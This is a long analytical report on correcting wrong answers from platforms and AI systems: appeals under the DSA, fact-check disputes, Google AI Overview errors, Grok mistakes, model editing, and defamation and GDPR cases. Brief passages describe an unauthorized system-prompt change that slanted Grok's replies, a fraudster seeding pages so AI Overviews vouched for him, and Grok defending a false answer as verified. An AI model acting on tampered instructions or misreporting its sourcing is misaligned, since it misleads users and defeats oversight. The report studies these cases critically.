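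The DSA normally allows outside bodies 90 days to decide an appeal, and Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026. That wait is tolerable for someone who wants an account back, but too long to help the author of a true post about where to vote tomorrow. A platform could put appeals about breaking news and elections first, or remove a disputed label while it reviews the evidence, though the second option would also help people who appeal in bad faith.

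A successful appeal matters only if the platform acts on it. User Rights measured how often content ended up in the state its decision required, including cases in which it agreed with the platform. Eder and colleagues report that the rate was close to 90 percent at TikTok and about 13 percent at Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the cases from the three hate-speech groups, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Binding decisions would solve this, but critics of the draft law feared that they would let private bodies do the work of courts. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* recommends closer cooperation and more transparency, among other measures. Publishing each platform's compliance rate would be an easy first step.

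Finally, after a successful appeal, the platform should correct the classifier as well as restore the post. Suppose 300 of the 500 successful appeals in the earlier example involve the same mistake, such as treating any mention of a hoax as an endorsement of it. If users wronged in this way appeal as often as others, the mistake caused about 3,000 wrong removals. The platform could fix it, recheck old decisions and restore 2,700 posts whose authors never appealed. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use outside rulings in this way, to adjust the thresholds of automated systems and to train moderators.

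Successful appeals make a biased training set. They overrepresent people who know the procedure and have something to lose, such as professional video makers, and they consist mainly of posts that the classifier should have left alone. Retraining a truth-labelling system on them would teach it to flag fewer claims, both true and false, unless the training data also contained falsehoods that the system had missed. Someone would have to find those by checking a random sample of the posts it cleared.

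## Documented wrong verdicts and how they were corrected

Reports on single cases can show how a mistake arose and what the platform did about it, while appeal statistics show only how many decisions the platform reversed. Case reports prove that a failure is possible, and sometimes which repair worked, but journalists look for striking errors, so the reports don't show how common the failure is. At a rough estimate of 78 million AI Overviews an hour, an error rate of one in a million would still produce almost 1,900 wrong overviews a day, more than enough for a newspaper investigation.

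### Facebook and the origin of the coronavirus

On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, Facebook began removing posts that said COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a company post that Facebook extended as its policy changed, lists the claim with other supposedly debunked ones, such as that vaccines don't work. Facebook warned that it might also remove pages, groups and accounts that repeatedly shared claims on the list.

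Facebook's ban on claims that COVID-19 was man-made lasted 107 days. On 26 May 2021, the company said it would no longer remove them, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19". Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) reported that President Biden had just ordered his aides to look for the origin of the virus. The Associated Press (2021) described rising pressure worldwide for an inquiry that would consider a possible laboratory leak.

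Nobody had shown that the virus was man-made, but Facebook was wrong to treat the question as settled. Large trials had shown that the vaccines worked, while there was no comparable evidence about where the virus came from, yet Facebook called the claims on both subjects "debunked". The best defence of the ban is that Facebook followed the health authorities of the day. But when a claim wasn't on its list of banned claims, Facebook only labelled and demoted posts that its outside fact-checkers rated false. Doing the same here would have left the arguments visible while the evidence was still changing.

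The May announcement covered only future removals. It didn't mention restoring deleted posts or lifting penalties on the people who had shared them. Since December 2020, Facebook had been notifying people who had interacted with some of the posts it removed, explaining why it considered the post false. The announcement didn't promise to send anyone a correction.

### The BMJ and its fact-checker

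Facebook's software also found copies of stories that outside fact-checkers had rated and applied the same verdicts to them. In March 2020, about 4,000 fact-checking articles led to warnings on about 40 million posts, an average of 10,000 posts per article. When people saw a warning, 95 percent of the time they did not go on to view the post. A single wrong rating could therefore keep many readers from viewing a story.

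The BMJ, a British medical journal, says one of its articles received a wrong verdict. On 2 November 2021 it published an investigation into Ventavia, a company that helped to run Pfizer's main COVID-19 vaccine trial. The article relied on documents from a whistleblower, Brook Jackson, and outside experts had reviewed it. On 10 November Lead Stories, one of Facebook's ten fact-checking contractors in the United States, rated the article "missing context" and wrote that the flaws it reported did not disqualify the trial's data.

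*Facebook versus the BMJ* (Coombes and Davies, 2022) reports that some readers then could not share the article at all. Others got a warning that it could mislead people, and Facebook told the administrators of one group that a post linking to it was "partly false". Dean Miller, who wrote the check, was evidently unsure of the rating's effect, telling the journal that as far as he knew it only added a flag and did not reduce the article's reach.

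Lead Stories did not identify a false statement in the article, but defended its check by saying that a true article can mislead. Miller (2021), in *Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter*, argued that the headline oversold the whistleblower and that anti-vaccine activists were citing the article as proof of fraud in the whole trial. This misuse was a real problem, and readers needed to know that faults at one contractor don't invalidate a large trial. But the label went on the article, even though the false claim was in the activists' posts. Lead Stories also called the BMJ a "news blog" in its check and noted that Jackson did not express "unreserved support" for COVID-19 vaccines, which has no bearing on whether the trial's records were sound.

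The BMJ had the expertise and the documents, but it could not find anyone with the power to reconsider the verdict. Lead Stories refused to withdraw the check and said that complaints about the wording of the warnings should go to Facebook. The Poynter Institute, which runs the International Fact-Checking Network, also referred the journal to Facebook. Meta replied that publishers must appeal to the fact-checker. After the BMJ sent an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg on 17 December, Lead Stories answered within a day, according to its *Context Matters* (2022). The warning was still there on 19 January 2022, 70 days after the check appeared.

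Coombes and Davies were writing about their own employer's dispute, but the replies they quote from Lead Stories and Meta support their account of the appeal. They also report that Instagram restricted the account of Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, for two weeks in October 2021. Instagram lifted the restriction after Cochrane complained publicly, but never explained why it had imposed it. Publicity may have helped Cochrane, but the BMJ also received plenty without the same result.

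### Google's summaries about liver tests

In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported on Google AI Overviews for health searches, which it had shown to charities and medical experts. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Another overview listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*.

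The overviews answered searches for the normal range of liver tests with lists of numbers and little explanation. They left out that the ranges vary with a patient's age, sex or ethnicity, so someone with serious liver disease could wrongly conclude that a result was normal and skip a follow-up appointment.

Google answered that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". It later told Gizmodo (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews*, 2026) that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was "not inaccurate". The liver ranges may have been correct and still misleading to patients for whom different ranges apply. Lead Stories and the BMJ had a similar dispute, but here the missing context could affect someone's treatment. Google's defence does not hold for the pancreatic cancer advice if the charity is right.

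By 11 January, Google had stopped showing AI Overviews for searches asking for the normal range of "liver blood tests" and "liver function tests". Gizmodo repeated both searches two days later and got ordinary excerpts from web pages. But Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust told *The Guardian* that small changes in wording, such as "lft reference range", still brought up AI Overviews (reported in Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice*, 2026). Google may have blocked that phrase since.

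Nobody outside Google can tell how long the errors had been appearing or how many patients saw them. *The Guardian* found that the same search could produce different summaries at different times, so repeating a search doesn't show what an earlier reader saw. Google announced no plan to contact those readers, although it could at least have put a correction on the results page. In November 2026 the same liver charity, now called Liver UK (2026), joined Cancer Research UK and others in asking the British government for safety standards for AI health information and proper monitoring of its effects on patients.

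### Grok and a photograph from Gaza

On 2 August 2025 Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for the news agency AFP, took a picture of Mariam Dawwas, a severely underweight nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. When X users asked Grok about the picture, it misidentified it as one of a seven-year-old girl in Yemen in October 2018. People shared the answer widely and accused Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted the photograph, of spreading disinformation, according to Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025), a report by AFP.

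AFP could prove the error because its own photographer had been there. When users challenged Grok, it first replied that it relied on verified sources, and later acknowledged the mistake. The next day it told other users that the photograph came from Yemen. The complaint had corrected only one reply, because acknowledging a mistake in one conversation doesn't change the model that answers the next one.

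AFP also showed the photograph to Le Chat, a chatbot by the French company Mistral, and it gave the same wrong answer, Yemen, even though Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles. Deutsche Welle's fact-checkers found that Grok had given the wrong location for two Associated Press photographs from Gaza in the same weeks, placing one in Iraq and one in Yemen. They used an ordinary reverse image search to find the agency's original of the first photograph and its date. The American senator Bernie Sanders had shared the second, and users were repeating Grok's answer under his post.

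In September 2026 Grok made the opposite mistake. It repeatedly described an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Chinese president Xi Jinping as authentic, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the picture, and Copilot said there wasn't enough evidence, so in this case a user who asked a second chatbot would have had reason to doubt Grok.

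### The prompt that changed Grok's answers

xAI has given a specific cause for a different failure. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed at once, because the answers had nothing to do with what they had asked. It went on for several hours, according to Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

xAI explained that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, as the company's statement in IT-Online puts it. The person had bypassed xAI's review process, and the company did not name them, Neowin (2025) reported. xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February too, according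 to The Decoder (2025), so whatever it did after the first one had not prevented a second.

xAI promised stricter review and began publishing Grok's system prompts. Publication lets outsiders look for slanted instructions, but they have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. It also wouldn't have helped with the Gaza photograph three months later, since no instruction about Yemen was needed to produce that mistake. And the May fault was unusually easy to spot. A change that slanted answers only when people asked about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

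### Blocking a query

An operator can correct a wrong answer at several points between the user's question and the model's reply. The quickest fix is to stop answering the question. Google could do this within days for the two liver searches, and a company can presumably do it within minutes in an emergency.

How many searches a block covers depends on how the operator defines the question. An exact phrase is easy to block, but a search that changes one word can still get through. Search Engine Journal cites an Ahrefs analysis of 146 million results pages in which 44.1 percent of medical searches triggered an AI Overview, so blocking two phrases addresses a tiny part of the problem. Blocking all questions resembling those about liver tests would catch the rewordings but also remove good answers.

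In October 2026, AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, would not tell users in the United States who had won the 2020 presidential election. Journalists who connected through other countries got the right answer, and so did people who asked Google's Gemini app. Google called the problem a technical gap, but Molloy (2026) points out in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that nobody outside the company can check this explanation. A block on election questions is another possible explanation.

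Blocking a query removes the overview, so auditors can't test whether the system would still give the wrong answer. The underlying fault may reappear in response to a phrase that nobody has tried.

### Correcting the pages a system reads

If a chatbot gets its answer from the web, a better page can change the answer without the operator doing anything. The best evidence for this is Full Fact's trial. The charity listed 39 major errors, 33 from before it published its fact-checks and six from afterwards. Five of the six were errors that continued, so the models stopped making the mistake for most of the claims. The fact-checks may not have caused every improvement, because chatbots' answers vary anyway and Full Fact had no comparison group of claims on which it published nothing.

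Grok had said that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had accused the United Kingdom of losing its "moral compass". After the fact-check appeared, Grok dropped that claim but made a new error, the sixth, by saying that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

A new page can correct a wrong answer only after the search engine has added it to its index, the stored copy of the web it answers from. Google tells site owners that it can take from a few days to a few weeks to revisit a page. Operators can speed this up for important pages. Semrush's *How Feature Upvote fixed Google's wrong AI Overview answer* describes a software company that took days to get an AI Overview to say that its product has an API. Semrush sells tools for this kind of work, so it has a reason to pick a success, but the timing is plausible.

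This route reaches every system that searches the web, including competitors' products, but it works equally well for falsehoods. In August 2026 American prosecutors charged Daejon Love, an Oregon man who allegedly posed as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, and an accomplice with defrauding at least 26 women of about $1.3 million. Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. According to the court documents, search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player", because he had said so on social media. He also posted screenshots of such an overview, according to *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026).

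Those women checked, as companies recommend, but the source pages belonged to the man they were checking on, who was unlikely to correct them. Victims of a false page can publish a true one, ask the site to remove the false one or, if it defames them, go to court. Until one of these works, only the operator can keep the page out of the answer.

### Changing the instructions

A new system prompt takes effect in every conversation with a product as soon as the operator installs it, so it suits general rules, such as telling a chatbot not to name the place and date of a photograph unless it has found the original. Such a rule might have prevented the error about Mariam Dawwas. It might also stop the chatbot from identifying pictures it would have got right, so an operator should test the rule on those as well as on pictures the chatbot gets wrong.

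The prompt is a poor place for individual facts. A prompt that listed every known error would soon be enormous, and the model might apply an item where it doesn't belong, as Grok did with South Africa. An operator can avoid most of this by keeping corrections in a separate database and adding one to the prompt only when a question calls for it. The database then needs a way to recognise reworded questions, which Google's block on liver searches missed.

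### Editing or retraining the model

When the error is in the model itself, its developer can try to change that one fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, showed that this is possible by making a model write as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. Their method treats part of the model as a table of facts. A grid of numbers *W* turns the model's internal representation of a subject, *k*₀, into information about that subject, *Wk*₀. To replace this with new information *v*, a simplified version of the edit is

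new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*₀)*k*₀ᵀ / (*k*₀ᵀ*k*₀)

For the edited subject, the output is exactly *v*. For any other representation *k*, the output shifts by the same change multiplied by *k*₀ᵀ*k* / (*k*₀ᵀ*k*₀), which measures how much *k* overlaps with *k*₀. A subject with no overlap is unaffected, while one with an overlap of 0.3 shifts by 30 percent of the change intended for the edited subject. The full method also reduces how much the edit disturbs representations that are common in ordinary text.

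The formula also suggests why an edit may not carry over to related questions. Suppose a developer edits a model to treat bixonimania as a hoax. The answer to "What causes bixonimania?" should change, because the question names the subject. But the model may still list bixonimania when asked "Which eyelid conditions can screen light cause?" Meng and colleagues noted this limitation, which arises because the model stores a fact separately in each direction.

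In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) used about 5,000 edits to test whether changing one fact in a model also changes related facts. For example, a model that learns that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp should also change its answer about who Jack's siblings are. The editing methods did not do this consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of them, which is a strong argument for the database of corrections.

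Editing a fact inside a model is less reliable than early tests suggested. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that edits succeeded about 39 percent of the time under realistic conditions, compared with more than 95 percent in earlier tests, mainly because those tests fed the model parts of the correct answer while it was answering. When the researchers made edits one after another, the methods failed badly by 1,000 edits, and a busy fact-checking system could easily need that many corrections in a week. These experiments used small open models, and editing may work better on larger ones.

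Retraining on corrected data can fix answers to related questions that an edit misses, because the corrected fact appears in many contexts. It is also the slowest repair and can take months. The new model may get answers wrong that the old one got right, so an auditor has to repeat the whole test, not just the question that failed. The developer can't recall any copies of the old model that people have downloaded, and text the old model wrote may end up in later training sets.

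Editing and retraining a model are both too slow for breaking news. A photograph that AFP took on 2 August could not have been in the training data of a model that was answering questions about it days later. Grok needed a search that found AFP's original, and an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the search found nothing.

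## What courts, regulators and independent auditors can compel

Google can correct a wrong AI Overview in several ways, but it may not do so unless a court or regulator gives it a reason to. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested a search for the German publisher Verlagshaus24 and the German word for "scam". The resulting overview began with "Yes" and said that the company lured customers into subscription traps, failed to unlock digital content they had paid for and kept changing its name. Six days later, another overview said that it billed people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls they couldn't remember.

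The overviews had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source they cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention Verlagshaus24. On 2 February a lawyer for its owner and a subsidiary complained by letter and e-mail. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that e-mail address and pointed to an online form, which the lawyer then used. A search on 10 February still produced similar accusations.

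### The Munich judgment

On 28 May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted most of the preliminary injunction that the two publishers wanted. German search engines normally have to act on a linked page only after somebody has told them about an obvious violation. Google relied on that rule, but the court treated the overviews as Google's own statements for three reasons:

1. The overviews answered the question in their own words and under their own headings, using an AI that Google had introduced and whose algorithms it controls.
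2. They contained accusations that none of the linked pages made. The court gave this reason the most weight.
3. The publishers couldn't sue the linked sites over statements those sites had never made. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be answerable for a falsehood that takes some investigation to recognise.

An overview that faithfully repeats a false page would be a harder case, because the victim could sue the page's author. But the court didn't excuse Google for accusations that might have come from customer reviews. It held that Google had adopted them by rewording them.

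Google also argued that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that whoever makes a false statement remains liable even if the reader could have disproved it. German press law already applies this rule to front-page headlines, because some people read no further. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. The Pew Research Center's browsing data supports this point, since people hardly ever clicked a cited source.

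Google had to prove that the most damaging factual claims were true. It offered customer reviews, which the court considered poor evidence because review sites don't verify what people post. The court thought the claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector was too mild to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers offered no evidence against it, so they lost on that claim. A court can therefore treat a claim as false because one side failed to prove it. That is a sensible way to settle a dispute, but an auditor should check the evidence before using the result as a reference label.

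By the time of the judgment, Google was showing a different overview, with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court issued the injunction anyway, because Google could not rule out a repetition and had not promised to pay a penalty if one occurred. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000. The order also applies outside Germany, according to PPC Land. Google said on 12 June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, Reuters). *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) noted that the ruling was not yet final.

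German courts don't all agree. On 1 June a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results, because it thought users understood them as summaries of other people's websites. The German law firm Grünecker prefers this approach in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The two rulings concern different laws, so both could stand, but the courts assumed different things about what readers think an overview is.

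A Frankfurt court had accepted in 2025 that Google could be liable for a false overview, but it dismissed the case because the overview was not false. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* also cites rulings from Hamburg and Hamm that point toward the same conclusion as Munich's. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle part of the question nationwide.

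### Proving fault in the United States

The Munich court did not have to decide whether anyone at Google was to blame. In the United States, however, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A language model has no knowledge in the legal sense, so the plaintiff has to show what the people responsible for it knew.

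Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, is suing Google in Delaware. He says he first complained in December 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist. The following February, a Google employee wrote to him that she had tried to help, had failed and had just resigned. His lawsuit concerns 22 outputs from August to October 2025, after two of his letters had reached Google's legal department. The outputs include accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google has not argued that the statements were true.

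On 24 July 2026, the judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026). Delaware sets a low bar at this stage, so the judge asked only whether Starbuck could conceivably prove his claims. The right people at Google might have learned of the same falsehoods from the letters and done nothing, but the judge did not decide whether this happened.

Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot's own answers. They allegedly included statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he accuses of constantly making things up. Google is surely right that such answers are weak evidence, since a chatbot can make up facts about its own design as easily as about Starbuck. Adams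 called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before seeing any evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this attempt to prove malice.

Starbuck can now use discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. He could ask for logs showing who received the statements and for internal messages about his complaints. Such records would be valuable to outside auditors. But he can demand only what bears on his own case, and a settlement could keep what he learns private.

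Google also cited *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided for OpenAI in May 2025. Adams noted that the Georgia court had ruled after discovery, with evidence that users had seen warnings about errors and no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect the false answer. Starbuck says he complained to Google before the statements appeared. Complaining first may therefore help a plaintiff prove fault, even if the company doesn't correct the answer.

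James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, makes a similar argument in Illinois. He says that he complained in May 2025 about overviews that described him as serving a life sentence, and that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error". In September 2026 a federal judge let part of his case continue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). In his amended complaint in October, Keene alleges that an overview still described him as serving a life sentence in June 2026. He has not yet proved these allegations. Google had argued that the overviews were not statements of fact because it warned that AI "may include mistakes", but the judge found that the parties disputed whether the warning had appeared.

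A private person or business usually has to prove only negligence, which is much easier. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. There had been no such lawsuit, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Wolf River sued in March 2025 and put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Its case is stronger than most because these customers can testify that they saw the claim, believed it and cancelled their contracts as a result.

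So far the parties in Wolf River have mostly fought over which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had acted too late, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The case went back to state court ten months after it began. A lawsuit can compensate a company for lost contracts, but it is far too slow to stop customers from reading a false answer.

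### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided, so Google usually isn't liable for a defamatory page in its search results. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. This makes sense for an invented lawsuit or criminal record, because nobody else provided the information. Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case did not include Section 230.

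The law is less clear when an overview accurately summarises a defamatory page. Google could argue that the page's author provided the information and its AI only shortened it. A plaintiff could reply, much as the Munich court did, that rewording the page creates a new statement. If American courts accepted Google's argument, a company would be liable for false claims its model invents but not for those it repeats from other pages, although both may mislead readers just as badly.

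Section 230 may also have become less useful for ending lawsuits early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled that it is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. The technology site Techdirt strongly criticises the ruling and says the law's main benefit was getting weak cases dismissed quickly. The ruling concerned social media, not generated text, but it could make AI companies more willing to settle.

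### The right to correct personal data

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people another way to challenge a false answer, without having to prove malice or lost business. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand corrections. The Munich publishers could not use it because it does not protect companies.

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Austria's data protection authority because ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date but could block answers to prompts that contained the person's name. This would also block accurate information about the person, which for a politician would be worse for the public than a wrong date of birth.

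A second complaint by noyb, in March 2025, was more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT about himself. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The false story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI gave it web search, but noyb objected that the falsehood might still be in the model. This is a reasonable concern, because a search result can hide an error without removing it, but outsiders can't easily check.

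Regulators have been stricter in principle than in practice. A task force of European data protection authorities said in May 2024 that companies can't use technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. Yet in April 2023 the Italian authority had let ChatGPT return to Italy after OpenAI offered to erase inaccurate personal information but said it could not correct it. Austria passed noyb's first complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. The Irish authority received it in September 2024 and was still working on it in March 2025.

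The problem is partly technical, since changing what a model has learned is slow or unreliable. A regulator could still require a fix that OpenAI can deliver, such as a database of corrections that the chatbot must consult before it answers questions about a person. The regulator could then test the fix by asking the chatbot the same question in fifty different ways.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

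The Digital Services Act gives users the right to appeal and also requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gets access to the company's data and premises and checks whether the company has met its duties under the law. These include assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the company has one month to adopt the recommendations or explain why it won't. It must then publish the report.

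AI Overviews are part of Google Search, which the European Commission designated as a very large search engine in 2023. In March 2024 the Commission asked Google, Microsoft and others how they handled the risks of generative AI, including false answers. Two months later it sent Microsoft a binding demand for internal documents about the AI features in Bing, and threatened fines if the company didn't reply.

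The law doesn't require an auditor to measure how many AI answers are wrong. An auditor could find that Google has a sensible procedure for assessing wrong medical answers and give it a positive opinion without checking a single overview about liver tests. Procedures matter, since a company that never looks for errors will seldom fix them, but a patient can't learn from that opinion how likely the next overview is to be wrong.

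Separate chatbots are harder to classify. The Commission can designate a search engine for the strictest rules once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, but ChatGPT also answers many questions without searching. The Act regulates intermediaries for other people's information, and OpenAI could use the Munich judgment's reasoning to argue that ChatGPT isn't one because generated answers are the provider's own statements. If that argument succeeded, it might be harder to compel an audit of a chatbot, though easier to sue its provider over its answers.

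Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data from the services the Commission has designated, to study systemic risks in the EU. A research team could ask Google for the random sample of overviews that the accuracy tests lacked, with the searches that produced them, and check the answers by hand. Google could ask the regulator to change the request to protect trade secrets or security, and some searches would reveal personal details. Neither seems a good reason to refuse a small sample with names and addresses removed.

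In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. Researchers who find errors can publish them, but they can't order a correction.

### Who chooses the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can hire a different one next year, so the auditor may go easy on it to keep the work. The Digital Services Act reduces this risk by banning fees that depend on the result and by barring auditors from selling the company related services for a year before and after the audit. It still lets the company choose its auditor, which *Outsider Oversight* recommends against.

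The best evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from companies comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes an experiment they ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew somebody might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

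The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Smoke is also easier to measure than the truth of a medical summary. But the method would transfer well. The Commission could assign auditors to platforms, pay them from a common fund and have a second team recheck a random sample of the verdicts the first team examined. If the two teams disagreed often, either the standard would be too vague or one team would be doing poor work.

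*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithm audits, and surveyed 152 people in the field. It found no widely used standard for these audits, so a company's claim that its product has been audited may mean very little. The paper recommends mandatory audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings and a formal way to assess auditors.

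Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The law lets employers decide whether their tools count, so the study could not determine whether the others were breaking the law or had concluded that it didn't apply to them. A law on truth-labelling should therefore specify which systems it covers, instead of letting operators judge whether their own systems decide what is true.

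### Claims without a plaintiff

Courts and data protection authorities can order a company to act on a particular statement, but someone has to bring the statement to them. The table compares the main routes.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can force | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation lawsuit | A person or company the statement harms | An end to the statement, damages or both | Falsehoods about nobody in particular |
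| Data protection complaint | A person the data describes | Correction or erasure, at least in principle | Companies, events and general facts |
| Yearly audit in the EU | The auditor of a designated service | A public report and a reply to its recommendations | Any required test of error rates |
| Researchers' data request in the EU | Approved researchers | Access to internal data | Power to order a correction |

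A false overview about vaccines or the history of a war doesn't defame any identifiable person. A vaccine's manufacturer might sue over a false claim about its own product, but it would have no case over a false claim that measles is harmless. Nobody could sue for defamation over bixonimania, since the disease has no patients and its inventor wanted the chatbots to fail. Someone who became ill after following bad advice might have a claim for the injury, but would have to prove that the answer caused it.

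LG München I noted that, beyond people's other legal rights, the EU's AI Act only lets them complain to a market surveillance authority. For general falsehoods, that leaves the yearly audits and researchers' data requests, which apply because the Digital Services Act counts harm to public health as a systemic risk. These have the least power over any single answer. The Commission could strengthen them by requiring auditors to measure error rates on health and election questions, where good reference labels are fairly easy to find.

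### When liability suppresses true statements

A company that pays for false statements but earns little from true ones has a reason to stop making either. Suppose a warning about a dishonest business is 98 percent likely to be true. It saves readers $50 on average if it is true and costs an honest business $1,000 if it is false. The expected benefit is $49 and the expected harm is $20, so the warning is worth showing. But if Google earns only $1 in goodwill from a true warning and must pay $1,000 for a false one, it expects to lose about $19 each time. It would do better to withhold the warning unless it was more than 99.9 percent certain.

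The figures are invented, but the worry is common. Grünecker warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own would encourage overly restrictive moderation. In *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, Manic (2026) expects answer engines to stop naming businesses they can't clearly identify. That would hurt small companies with common names, even if nobody had said anything bad about them. By contrast, the actual malice rule in American law lets some false statements about public figures go unpunished so that people aren't afraid to publish true ones.

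The Munich case doesn't support the worst fears. Google replaced the false overview with one that distinguished the two companies, so readers still got the warning about the dubious one. The court left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains. A duty that began with a complaint would be manageable, because Google could compare the disputed sentences with the pages it had cited. In this case, a few minutes' reading would have been enough to find the error.

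Complaints could do more harm when they come from dishonest businesses. A fraudulent company has an incentive to tell Google that a true warning is false, and Google may find it cheaper to remove the overview than to investigate. Readers won't know the warning existed, so they won't complain. An auditor could check for this by searching for businesses convicted of fraud and seeing whether the overviews still mention the convictions.
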